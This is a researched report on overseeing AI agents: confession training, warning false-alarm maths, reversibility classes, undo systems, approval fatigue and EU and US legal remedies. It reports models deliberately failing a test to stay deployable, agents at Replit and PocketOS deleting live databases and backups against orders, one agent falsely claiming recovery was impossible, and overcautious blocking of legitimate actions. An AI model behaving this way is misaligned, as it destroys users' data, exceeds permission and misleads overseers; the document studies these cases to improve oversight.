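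Barak and colleagues found that, with a later version of the training, models that had misbehaved were more likely to name the instruction they had broken. Before, they had often said they were unsure. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model read that the developer would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, giving it a reason to fail on purpose. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay under the limit.

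The more serious limitation for oversight is that a model cannot confess to a mistake it has not detected. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, either over ambiguous instructions or because the model did not realise it had made a mistake. An AI that invents a roof price because the scan is unreadable may later admit the guess, but one that misreads £140,000 as £40,000 will probably confirm that every figure matches the quotation it came from. Confessions would have suited the Epoch AI experiment much better, since both models recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores.

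Confessions also cover only what the request asks about, so a model might answer honestly but not reveal a problem nobody thought to ask about, as Barak and colleagues acknowledge. And if a confession reports no faults, the judge can verify it only by checking the whole answer, which confessions were supposed to make easier. The argument for honesty may therefore weaken as models get better at predicting which lies a judge will accept.

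One alternative keeps the training for honesty separate from the main model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts an honest "personality" in a small add-on that is switched off while the model does its ordinary work. Training the add-on therefore cannot make the main answers worse. Training for confessions might, because the same model produces the answers and the confessions. The add-on would still have trouble reporting a misread figure if nothing in the model registered the mistake.

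### The cost of warnings

A confession or an automatic check is useful only if someone acts on it, and people have limited time for warnings. Suppose a program checks 1,000 figures in the company's draft budgets, of which 10 are wrong. It flags 90% of the wrong figures and 5% of the correct ones:

- real errors flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- correct figures flagged: 990 × 0.05 = 49.5

The manager gets about 59 warnings, and only 9 of them, or 15%, are real. In general, if *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate:

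share of warnings that are real = *de* ÷ (*de* + *f*(1 − *e*))

The next table shows what happens if the developer improves either the warnings or the AI.

| | Warnings | Real errors among them | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 58.5 | 9 | 15% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 1% | 18.9 | 9 | 48% |
| AI makes only 1 error per 1,000 figures | 50.9 | 0.9 | 2% |

Reducing false alarms makes the warnings much more useful, whereas catching all 10 errors would raise the share of warnings that point to real errors only to 17%. The last row shows that when the AI is more accurate, each warning is less likely to be right, because there are fewer errors to find but about as many correct figures to flag by mistake. If the manager gets tired of false alarms and checks a random half of the warnings, she will catch about half of the flagged errors.

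Psychologists call this loss of response the *cry-wolf effect*. They distinguish *compliance*, which is acting on an alarm, from *reliance*, which is assuming that all is well when no alarm sounds. False alarms tend to reduce compliance, and missed events tend to reduce reliance. A program that rarely misses errors can therefore make people more likely to commit an omission error by overlooking one that it does miss.

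The evidence on false alarms is mixed. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) tested student pilots who steered while watching for aircraft on a collision course. In one experiment, the alert gave 10 false alarms and missed 10 conflicts in 80 events. In another, it gave 16 false alarms and missed four. Pilots who got more false alarms responded about a second later in some conditions, but they were much better at telling real conflicts from harmless traffic, and they steered more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the improvement, although waiting longer may have made the conflicts easier to judge.

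About 70% of the alerts in the second experiment were real, compared with 15% of the manager's warnings. Wickens and Colcombe caution that the cry-wolf effect may be stronger where real events are rare. They also tested an alert with a middle level for uncertain cases. It brought no general benefit and sometimes made pilots slower or less accurate. A designer who wants to replace a simple warning with "high", "medium" and "low" confidence should check that this helps.

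Frequent false alarms do not always teach professionals to ignore true ones. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 real-world alerts, of which 47% were false. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late. They often acted before the alert, which suggests that they were following the traffic themselves rather than depending on the alarm. A manager who first sees a budget when a warning appears has not been following it in this way.

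False alarms are also less of a burden if the manager can dismiss them quickly. If she has to spend five minutes searching her email for each quotation, 59 warnings take nearly five hours. If the quotation opens beside the figure and she can check it in ten seconds, they take about ten minutes. The company could also limit warnings to figures above £10,000, if it is willing to miss errors in smaller ones.

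### Test whether people catch more errors

A company should test a new display by planting subtle errors and comparing how often people catch them with the old and new versions. It should assign the errors to the two versions at random, so that neither version gets the errors that are easier to catch.

Some of the planted errors should come with a misleading report. The test could include a green tick next to a requirement the agent did not meet, or a summary that marks a job as complete when three invoices are missing. Otherwise the company will learn only how well the display works when the agent's report is accurate.

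Asking people which display they prefer is a poor substitute for measuring whether they catch errors. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants preferred the specification overall but thought Magentic-UI's original display was the best for checking answers. Stated confidence is no better a guide, because it rose in the final study while error detection did not.

The test also needs enough planted errors. To have an 80% chance of picking up a rise in the detection rate from 54% to 70%, a company would need about 140 for each display, assuming independent results. With 24 per display, as in the final study, it could easily miss an improvement of that size. If a large enough test shows that confidence has risen but detection has not, the company should remove whatever is reassuring people, perhaps the green ticks, and test again.

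## Sort actions by whether they can be undone, and set checks to match

Catching an error helps only while someone can still repair it. Suppose the apartment company lets an agent pay its bills, and on a Monday morning the agent sends £8,000 to the wrong account. If the bank can recall payments until midnight, a clerk who notices at five o'clock that day gets the money back, but one who notices on Thursday has to ask the account holder to return it.

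An action is *reversible* if someone with the right authority can fully restore the earlier state. The *undo window* is how long this remains possible after the action. The payment has a window of a few hours. A change to a shared document may have a window of several months, because the editing software keeps old versions. An email to the owners has almost none. The company should compare each window with the time people take to notice a mistake. Nobody noticed the £40,000 roof mistake for a year, so a one-month window would not have helped.

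### Restoring is different from compensating

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by what it takes to reverse them. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Some can be undone exactly, such as creating a file, which the agent can then delete. Others cannot be undone exactly, but a further step makes the result acceptable, such as sending a correction after a wrong email or cancelling a booking and paying the fee. The rest are irreversible, such as settling a payment or deleting the only copy of some data.

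Compensating for a mistake often doesn't undo all its effects. If the agent bills an owner £5,000 too much, a corrected bill a week later fixes the company's accounts, but she may already have sold shares to pay the first one. Disclosures are worse because they can't be undone at all. If the agent emails one owner's debts to the other nineteen flats, the company can delete the message from its server and apologise, but the neighbours will still know about the debts.

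Zhai and colleagues prove that when an earlier action conflicts with what the user turns out to want, a compensable action always takes some effort or expense to correct, and an irreversible one makes it impossible to satisfy the user fully. This follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, a more capable model may send fewer wrong emails, but it still can't unsend them, so the company has to change the agent's tools or the order of its work to make the remaining mistakes easier to fix. For example, the agent could prepare all twenty invoices before sending any, so that a mistake in the third is still easy to fix while the agent works on the tenth.

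### Five levels of reversibility

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) turns this idea into a scale called Reversibility Classes, with a suggested rule for each level. The examples from the apartment company are invented.

| Level | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a quotation | Act freely |
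| R1, restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Editing a private draft budget after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable result at a limited cost | Booking a surveyor who charges £40 for cancellation | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Cancelling a resident's door pass | Ask each time |
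| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the action or make up for it | Emailing an owner's debts to the neighbours | Never act without approval |

An action counts as restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the agent can write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of a change to a supplier's bank details may meet the first condition, but it doesn't give the agent permission to change them back. An edit to a draft budget on the company's own drive can meet all three conditions until someone emails the budget to the owners.

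The same tool can belong to different levels depending on how the agent uses it. A database tool might read one record or delete them all, so Waghmare and Sufi set a tool's level by its most serious effect and lower it only for narrow uses they have described in advance. An unclassified tool counts as R4. The agent's owner can also lower a level by saving a copy first, but if the save fails, the original level applies.

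Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools from 20 servers that connect agents to other software. They put 62.1% in R0, 5.8% in R1, 3.4% in R2, 7.3% in R3 and 21.5% in R4. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4. These are shares of the tools available, and agents may use the harmless ones far more often.

Toolmakers can already attach simple hints to a tool, such as "read-only" or "destructive". The hints don't specify whether an action can be undone, who can undo it, or for how long. When Waghmare and Sufi converted the hints into levels, the result differed from their own label for 118 of 481 tools. No combination of hints produced R2, so a booking with a small cancellation fee was grouped with either the freely reversible actions or the serious ones.

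The levels don't measure how much harm an action does before someone reverses it. If an agent turns off a building's heating on a January night, someone can turn it back on with one click, but an elderly resident may have fallen ill by morning. The company needs a separate limit for actions like that.

### Disputed labels and lost work

The labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. He agreed with the registry on 75, chose a higher level for 67 and chose a lower one for six. An AI had proposed most of his ratings, and he approved them in batches, so the review was not an independent check and does not measure the registry's accuracy. Even so, it shows that two careful readings of the same scale can produce different ratings.

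Some of the disagreement is over whether automatic notifications count as disclosure. Under the rules, a message sent to outsiders is R4, but a notification sent as a side effect of another change doesn't count. A reviewer who counts these notifications will rate more tools as irreversible. Changing a repair date, for example, is harder to reverse than it looks if the change automatically texts every resident. A company that adopts the scale should decide whether to count such notifications for its own tools.

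Restoring an earlier state can also do new damage. In one experiment, an agent edited a file, a colleague then edited another paragraph, and the system restored the copy it had saved before the agent's edit. This erased the colleague's work in all four versions of the test. A safer method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit. Another method merged the changes, which removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. When both had edited the same line, this method also stopped and left the conflict for a person to resolve.

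The same thing happened with a database. Deleting a table the agent had created made the database look exactly as it had before, but also deleted a row someone had added in the meantime. A company that tests its undo button should therefore include work that other people add after the agent's action, and check that undoing the action doesn't delete it.

Recovery can depend on which browser the agent uses. Waghmare and Sufi closed tabs that contained unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain box came back in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. Labeling "close tab" as either reversible or irreversible can't be right in every case, so a company should test recovery on its own systems.

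### Ways to undo an agent's work

The most direct method is to save a snapshot before each action. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves both the state of the agent's environment and the agent's record of its work so far. An AI reviewer checks the work when the agent asks for help or after a certain number of steps, and sooner if the work looks doubtful. If the reviewer decides to go back, the system looks for the latest snapshot that doesn't contain the cause of the failure, to keep as much good work as possible. The agent also keeps notes on what went wrong to avoid repeating the mistake. In tests on long tasks, this raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points. The longer the reviewer waits, the more later steps depend on the error.

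Snapshots work only for things that the system can save and restore. For bookings and other changes in somebody else's system, Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, pair each step with a compensating step. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get the train, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. In general, for steps *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ with compensating steps *C*₁, *C*₂, …, *C*ₙ:

if *T*ⱼ fails, run *C*ⱼ₋₁, *C*ⱼ₋₂, …, *C*₁

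The reverse order matters when later steps depend on earlier ones. An agent that has opened an account and paid money into it has to withdraw the money before closing the account. This method, called a *saga*, comes from 1980s database research. It starts undoing steps only when one visibly fails, so if the agent books a hotel in the wrong city and every booking succeeds, the saga doesn't cancel anything.

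*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs faults in cloud computing services and gives the job of undoing to a separate agent. This agent keeps a list of the actions taken, and if an attempted repair makes the fault worse, it reverses them so that the system can try something else. In *SREGym* (2026), a set of tests for such agents, STRATUS running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest repair rate, 78.5%, which the study attributes to this ability to undo and retry. Undoing makes it safer to experiment, but the model still has to find the right repair, and with a weaker model, Kimi K2.5, STRATUS had the lowest rate, 40.4%.

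A system can also check whether an action can be undone before taking it. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a person first lists which tools reverse or compensate for others. Before the agent changes anything, POLAR searches this list for a sequence of steps that would reverse the change. It scores each step from 0 to 1 and uses the lowest score for the whole sequence. POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80 or if there is no complete sequence. For example, a cancellation that recovers only 70% of a ticket's value might score 0.7, so POLAR would stop the agent from buying the ticket.

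This caution can make agents worse at their tasks. Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. On airline tasks, one weak model's score rose from 0.291 to 0.473, but the strongest model's fell from 0.660 to 0.541, probably because customers sometimes need an irreversible action and a strong agent would usually have taken the right one. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm POLAR prevented.

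Researchers studied reversibility long before agents could book flights. Classical planning research called an action reversible if some later sequence of actions restored the initial state. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, *Leave no Trace* (2017) trained agents to avoid states from which they could not reliably return. Later work penalised agents for cutting off states they could otherwise have reached. Those agents mostly acted in simulations that a researcher could restart, but a company has no equivalent way to undo everything its agent has done to customers.

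### Undo features often disappoint

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features in 38 agent products. Of these, 19 described a full recovery, 54 a partial one, and 45 a failure, while 10 were unclear. Rolling back the agent's changes worked fully in one of 15 reports, and resuming an interrupted job did so in one of 27. One user ran an undo command after a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved work. Another found that the product reversed the main agent's edits but not those of the agents working under it.

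These numbers aren't failure rates, because most of the reports come from pages where users describe faults, and people whose undo button worked have little reason to write there. They still suggest that a company should test an undo feature before relying on it. Logs had a better record, with seven full recoveries and no outright failures in 25 reports, because they helped people work out what had happened and repair the damage by hand.

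Hapuarachchi also found that none of the 38 products could compensate for an agent's actions in outside systems. Researchers have built tools that do this, such as SagaLLM, but he found no public evidence that anyone used the research systems in real work, except for a general agent framework.

An agent may not know whether there is anything to undo. Suppose it pays the roofer, the payment goes through, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If the agent tries again, the roofer gets paid twice. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models in this situation. The models completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation went missing, they reached the right result in only 46.7% of the trials they could otherwise complete. An agent that simply retried duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

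A good remedy is for the agent to attach a unique key to each request, so that the receiving service ignores a second request with the same key. This raised the success rate from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals and from 65% to 100% for wire transfers. However, only three of the 12 services in the test supported such keys, so the apartment company should check that its payment provider supports them before it lets an agent pay bills.

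### When a check is worth its cost

A check before the action is most useful when people would otherwise notice the mistake too late. It is worth having if:

*c* × *e* × *L* × *P*(not noticed in time) > cost of the check

Here *c* is the checker's detection rate, *e* is the share of actions that are wrong, and *L* is the loss if nobody reverses the mistake.

Suppose a company uses an agent to delete old project folders. In 2% of deletions, the agent removes a folder that someone still needs, and losing one for good costs $5,000. A checker would catch 60% of these mistakes. With no undo window, the check would prevent an average of 0.6 × 0.02 × $5,000 = $60 in losses per deletion.

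Now suppose deleted folders stay in a recycle bin for *w* days, and people take *m* days on average to notice that one is missing. If they are equally likely to notice on any given day, the time to notice follows an exponential distribution:

*P*(not noticed in time) = e^(−*w*/*m*)

(The e in this formula is the mathematical constant 2.718…, not the error rate.) The middle column of the table uses an average of 10 days. The last column assumes that nobody notices 30% of the mistakes until they have caused the full loss, and that the rest follow the same pattern as before.

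| Undo window | Value of the check if people notice after 10 days on average | Value if 30% of mistakes stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| None | $60 | $60 |
| 2 days | $49 | $52 |
| 7 days | $30 | $39 |
| 30 days | $3 | $20 |
| Unlimited | $0 | $18 |

If the check takes five minutes of an employee's time and costs $5, it is worthwhile with a 7-day window but not with a 30-day one. This conclusion depends on people noticing the mistake. In the last column, the check is always worth at least $18, because the recycle bin can't help with a mistake that nobody notices, however long it keeps the folders.

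Lengthening the window may be better value than adding a check. Under the middle column's assumptions, wrong deletions without a check cost the company an average of about $50 per deletion with a 7-day window and $5 with a 30-day one. The longer window therefore saves about $45 per deletion, more than the $30 the check saves, and may require only some extra disk space.

The calculation assumes undoing always works. If it works only half the time, the check is worth about $32 even with a 30-day window, slightly more than with a 7-day window and undoing that always works. The company should test the recycle bin before deciding it can do without the checker. The calculation also leaves out the cost of restoring folders. If restoring each folder costs $200, the value of the check with a 30-day window rises from $3 to about $5.

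The assumption about timing can matter much more. If employees open certain folders only when they prepare the annual accounts, they will notice almost nothing until the end of the year. A 30-day window would then be nearly useless for those folders, even if the average time to notice across all folders were short.

The checker may also catch a smaller share of the mistakes that other people are slow to notice. If she catches 60% of all wrong deletions but only 30% of those that nobody else would notice in time, the check with a 7-day window is worth $15, not $30. Planting errors of this kind and counting how many she catches would give a better estimate of *c*.

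### Who noticed, and what they got back

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of a project run by the investor Jason Lemkin, even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. Lemkin noticed the deletion and described it in public posts on 18 July. The agent told him that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data manually, according to Fortune (2025). LatestLY reports that he wrote the same day that the rollback had worked after all. Replit's instructions already explained that a rollback included changes to the database, according to The Stack.

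Lemkin could have undone the damage the whole time, but the agent's false report gave him a reason to stop trying. Information about what someone can still recover should therefore come from the system that holds the backups. Replit later separated test databases from live ones, improved its rollbacks and added a mode in which the agent can only plan.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, had much less control over its recovery. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted its live database and the attached backups with a single command. The founder, Jeremy Crane, described the loss in a public post the next day, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Noticing quickly did not help him much, because the cloud provider, Railway, kept data for 48 hours if a customer deleted it through the website but erased it at once if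 the command came from a program.

Railway first indicated that it could not recover the data but later recovered it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The service was down for 30 hours, which disrupted the rental businesses that used it, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, the deletion looked like R4 but turned out to be R3, because recovery depended on Railway's staff. Railway now gives programs the same 48 hours. That should be enough time to notice the loss of a whole database, since customers will complain within minutes, but a single missing booking might go unnoticed until a driver arrives to collect the car.

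In September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported a developer's allegation that the coding agent Claude Code had wiped out his work. The agent itself admitted the deletion, according to *«Я кое-что сломал»* ("I broke something") (Antipov, 2026), but it had also deleted data that could have helped reverse the changes. This case and the PocketOS case suggest that a backup offers little protection if the agent can delete it. Backups should be stored where the agent's password or access key doesn't work.

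News reports give a poor idea of which deletions are typical, because they favor losses that are hard to overlook and make a good story, such as a deleted database or the television season in Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*. If an agent deletes one tenant's repair history, no journalist will write about it, and the company may not find out until after its backups have expired.

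### How often agents take irreversible actions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Claude, and estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% of the actions came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions, and 73% appeared to have some human involvement.

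The 0.8% of actions doesn't contradict the 21.5% of tools in R4, because agents use some tools much more than others. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, where agents constantly read and edit files. An agent that answers customers' emails would have a far higher share of irreversible actions. Claude classified the actions without seeing everything that happened afterward, and it sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for human involvement as upper limits. Those figures are also averages over all actions, so the irreversible ones could have had much more or much less supervision than the rest.

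People supervised simple tasks more closely than complex ones. They had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. In Claude Code, new users let the agent work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

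Anthropic concludes that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, and that requiring approval for every action would add work without necessarily making anyone safer. This is reasonable for actions with an undo window. A developer who sees the agent editing the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version. The argument doesn't work for a sent email, or for a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which took nine seconds and had no undo window at the time.

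### When approval becomes a habit

A common objection to approval requests is that people soon click "yes" without reading them. Sorting actions by level would help if it reduced the number of requests, but so far there is little evidence that it does. Waghmare and Sufi counted how many requests their rules would have produced in 1,209 recorded runs of an agent doing harmless work. The total was 1,904, or about 1.6 per run. A much simpler rule, requiring approval before any action that writes something, would have produced 1,895.

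The extra requests may add some protection. In 29 other runs, an attacker had tricked the agent into a harmful action that the researchers could identify. Their rules would have stopped all 29, compared with 18 for the simpler rule. But stopping the additional 11 depends on treating a visit to a web page as a possible data leak. A third rule, which triggers a request only for high-severity actions, would have cut the requests to 1,087 but stopped only nine of the attacks.

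The average of 1.6 requests comes from short jobs of about seven actions each. At the same rate, a job with 100 actions would produce about 22 requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that repeated approval requests wear people down. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of requests, but that proves little because most of the commands are safe. For a better test, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

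These testers had none of their own files at risk, so developers may be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic also ran the study on its own product to support a change it wanted to make. But one user in Hapuarachchi's collection made a similar mistake outside a test. When a software installation got stuck, the user clicked "allow always", and the agent went on to delete their home folders.

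A check is worth much less when the checker catches few mistakes. In the example of the project folders with a 7-day window, the check is worth about $7 instead of $30 if the checker catches 13.6% of mistakes, and about $2.50 if they catch 5%. Each request may also make the next one less effective, so estimates of a check's value should subtract the attention it takes from later ones. An unnecessary question about an R1 action can therefore do harm, even if answering it takes a second.

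One response is to let software do the routine checking. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed at something outside the user's own environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study. The testers refused only six that it had allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't asked for was also less common in auto mode (2.4%) than under manual approval (6.3%). That comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

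Auto mode still allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing important changes to live systems themselves, which fits the suggested rules for R3 and R4.

People also seem to pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may reject many plans over taste, so this doesn't prove that they notice more dangers. An agent may also depart from a plan after the user accepts it. But one decision about a plan can replace dozens of small ones, and the agent can then ask separately about only the few steps that can't be undone.

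The apartment company could do this with its emails. The agent would draft them during the day and hold them until four o'clock, when the manager would see one list with each recipient next to the subject line. She would make one decision instead of twenty, and anyone could correct the drafts before then. If she starts to approve the list without reading it, an occasional planted error, such as a debt reminder addressed to the wrong flat, would reveal this before a real error goes out.

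## Give affected people notice, a way to complain and an audit that does not depend on them

The people an AI mistake harms often know things that the company's own checkers don't. One of the owners might have questioned the £40,000 roof if the company had sent them the draft budget with the contractor's quotation attached. A company can make this kind of correction more likely in four steps, and it needs a fifth for the mistakes that people still miss:

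1. Tell people that an AI system was involved.
2. Show them the output or the reasons for it.
3. Let them contest it, ideally before it takes effect.
4. Pass valid complaints to someone who can change the system.
5. Check a random sample of cases that nobody complained about.

A line on the company's website stating that it "may use AI" achieves little by itself, because it gives the owners nothing to compare with what they know. If they also had the draft budget and the quotation, they could check that the two numbers match.

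### What patients find in their own notes

Patients can notice mistakes in their medical notes once they have access to them. In a study published in 2020, Sigall Bell and colleagues surveyed patients at three US health systems who could read their doctors' notes online. Of the 22,889 who had read at least one note in the past year, 21% reported finding a mistake, and about 42% of those patients (9% of all readers) considered it serious. The mistakes they described as very serious included wrong diagnoses, wrong medications and notes about a different patient.

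Nobody checked these reports against the facts, and only about a fifth of the invited patients responded. Patients who had found a mistake may have been more willing to respond. In an earlier pilot at a Boston hospital, Bell and colleagues gave patients a form for reporting problems and had clinicians review the reports. The clinicians judged roughly two-thirds of the possible mistakes to be definite or possible safety concerns. But only about one in 12 patients who read their notes used the form, so the hospital could not assume that the others had found nothing wrong.

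Doctors increasingly use AI to draft these notes. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* describes a Yale study from May 2026 in which first-year medical students revised their notes using AI drafts. The quality of their notes generally held up, but the drafts often left out important details, such as how long a symptom had lasted. A patient can easily supply that detail. If she tells the doctor that her cough began six weeks ago, the doctor may order an X-ray that a week-old cough would not justify.

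But she may not notice the missing detail, because omissions are harder to spot than wrong statements. A clinic could help by asking her specific questions, such as "Does this note say when your cough started?", and by sending the note the same day, while she remembers the visit. She is less likely to recognise a wrong dose or an examination finding that the AI invented. Bell's survey took place before AI drafting was common, so its 21% is not an estimate for AI-written notes.

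### What the law requires as of December 2026

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops an AI system, from the *deployer*, which uses it. Its strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists many of these, including systems used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Amendments in July 2026 postponed many of the high-risk duties. The table also includes the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, and three sets of American rules.

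| Rule | What it provides | Who can set it in motion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Notice that a person is dealing with an AI or its output | Provider or deployer | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Notice that a high-risk system helps to decide about a person | Deployer | Applies from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of a decision | Affected person | Probably unusable before 2 December 2027 |
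| AI Act, Article 85 | A complaint to a public authority | Anyone | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A report of a serious incident | Provider; deployers have a related duty under Article 26 | Not postponed by name, but covers only high-risk systems |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Human review of a fully automated decision | Affected person | Applies since 2018 |
| US adverse-action notices | Reasons for refusing credit | Lender; the applicant can then dispute the data | In force |
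| California's SB 53 | A report of a critical safety incident | Developer; the public can also report | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A report of a critical safety incident | Developer | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The notice duty in Article 50 leaves out many of the people who most need it. According to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), it covers products, high-risk or not, that talk to users, generate text or media, or score people's emotions or biometrics. A hiring filter that reads applications and sends no messages does none of these things, so Article 50 doesn't require anyone to tell the applicants about it.

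Article 26 does cover such a filter. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must inform people who are subject to AI-assisted decisions. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* lists the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Even then, many existing systems will be exempt. Under the European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Act applies to high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new date, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A private company that keeps using an unchanged filter may therefore never have to tell applicants about it under this article.

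The right to an explanation depends on the affected person asking for it. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, she can ask the deployer what role the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The amendments don't explicitly postpone this right, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems don't apply until December 2027. A request before then would therefore probably fail.

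People often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court, according to a manual on the Austrian social ministry's website (Sozialministerium, 2025). An opinion article from the research programme AlgoSoc expresses doubt that the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act will add much, because the GDPR already contains an equivalent right and the new one covers only high-risk systems. Neither right helps people who have no reason to ask for an explanation.

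Anyone can complain under Article 85, including an organisation that has spotted a pattern no single applicant could see. But the complaint must allege a breach of the Act, and a decision can be wrong without breaching it. Authorities must take complaints into account in their supervision, but the article's text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, does not entitle the person who complains to a new decision.

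Finding the right authority can also be difficult. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* accepts complaints only about systems that the EU's AI Office alone supervises. These are mainly systems made by the developer of the underlying general-purpose model, and systems inside very large platforms and search engines. Complaints about other systems go to national authorities, and in summer 2026 several countries had not yet appointed theirs, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). People who use the Commission's tool must also give their names and contact details, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026). This requirement might deter an employee from complaining about her employer's system.

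Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Affected people have no formal role in either process, though they can tell the company what happened. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, providers generally have up to 15 days to report, but only 10 days for a death and two for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The maximum period runs from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so if neither notices a mistake, the period never begins. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists the provider's duty as applying from 2 August 2026, but that duty, like Article 86, depends on the postponed classification of high-risk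 systems.

Article 22 of the GDPR is more useful to a rejected applicant today. It restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company can make such decisions if a law authorises them, a contract requires them or the person explicitly consents. In the last two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The GDPR also requires the company to tell her that it decides this way. The delivery company's filter rejected 800 people without any human involvement, so an applicant with a foreign licence could ask for a person to review her file, and the reviewer would see the licence at once.

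A company might try to avoid Article 22 by adding a person who approves whatever the AI recommends. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice limited one version of this when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The European Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 in November 2025, so anyone relying on the article should check the current text.

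In the United States, rejected credit applicants are entitled to notice without having to ask whether a machine was involved. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns down a completed application must notify the applicant within 30 days and either give specific reasons or explain how to get them. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles the applicant to a free copy and lets her dispute errors in it. She can check a reason such as "income too low" against her payslips, whether a person or a model made the decision. But she can't tell from a notice about her own application whether the lender treats people like her worse than others.

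California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and New York's RAISE Act requires them to do so within 72 hours. California's definition includes deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Members of the public can also report these incidents in California, but a wrong bill for £5,000 would not qualify, even if the woman who received it lived there.

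### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

Appeals can be misleading evidence of how accurate a company's decisions are, though companies sometimes cite them for this purpose. One example is Medicare Advantage, a set of private, government-funded health insurance plans mainly for Americans aged 65 and over. These plans often require *prior authorization*, meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before it will pay. Insurers increasingly use AI in this process, but the public figures don't show which denials involved it.

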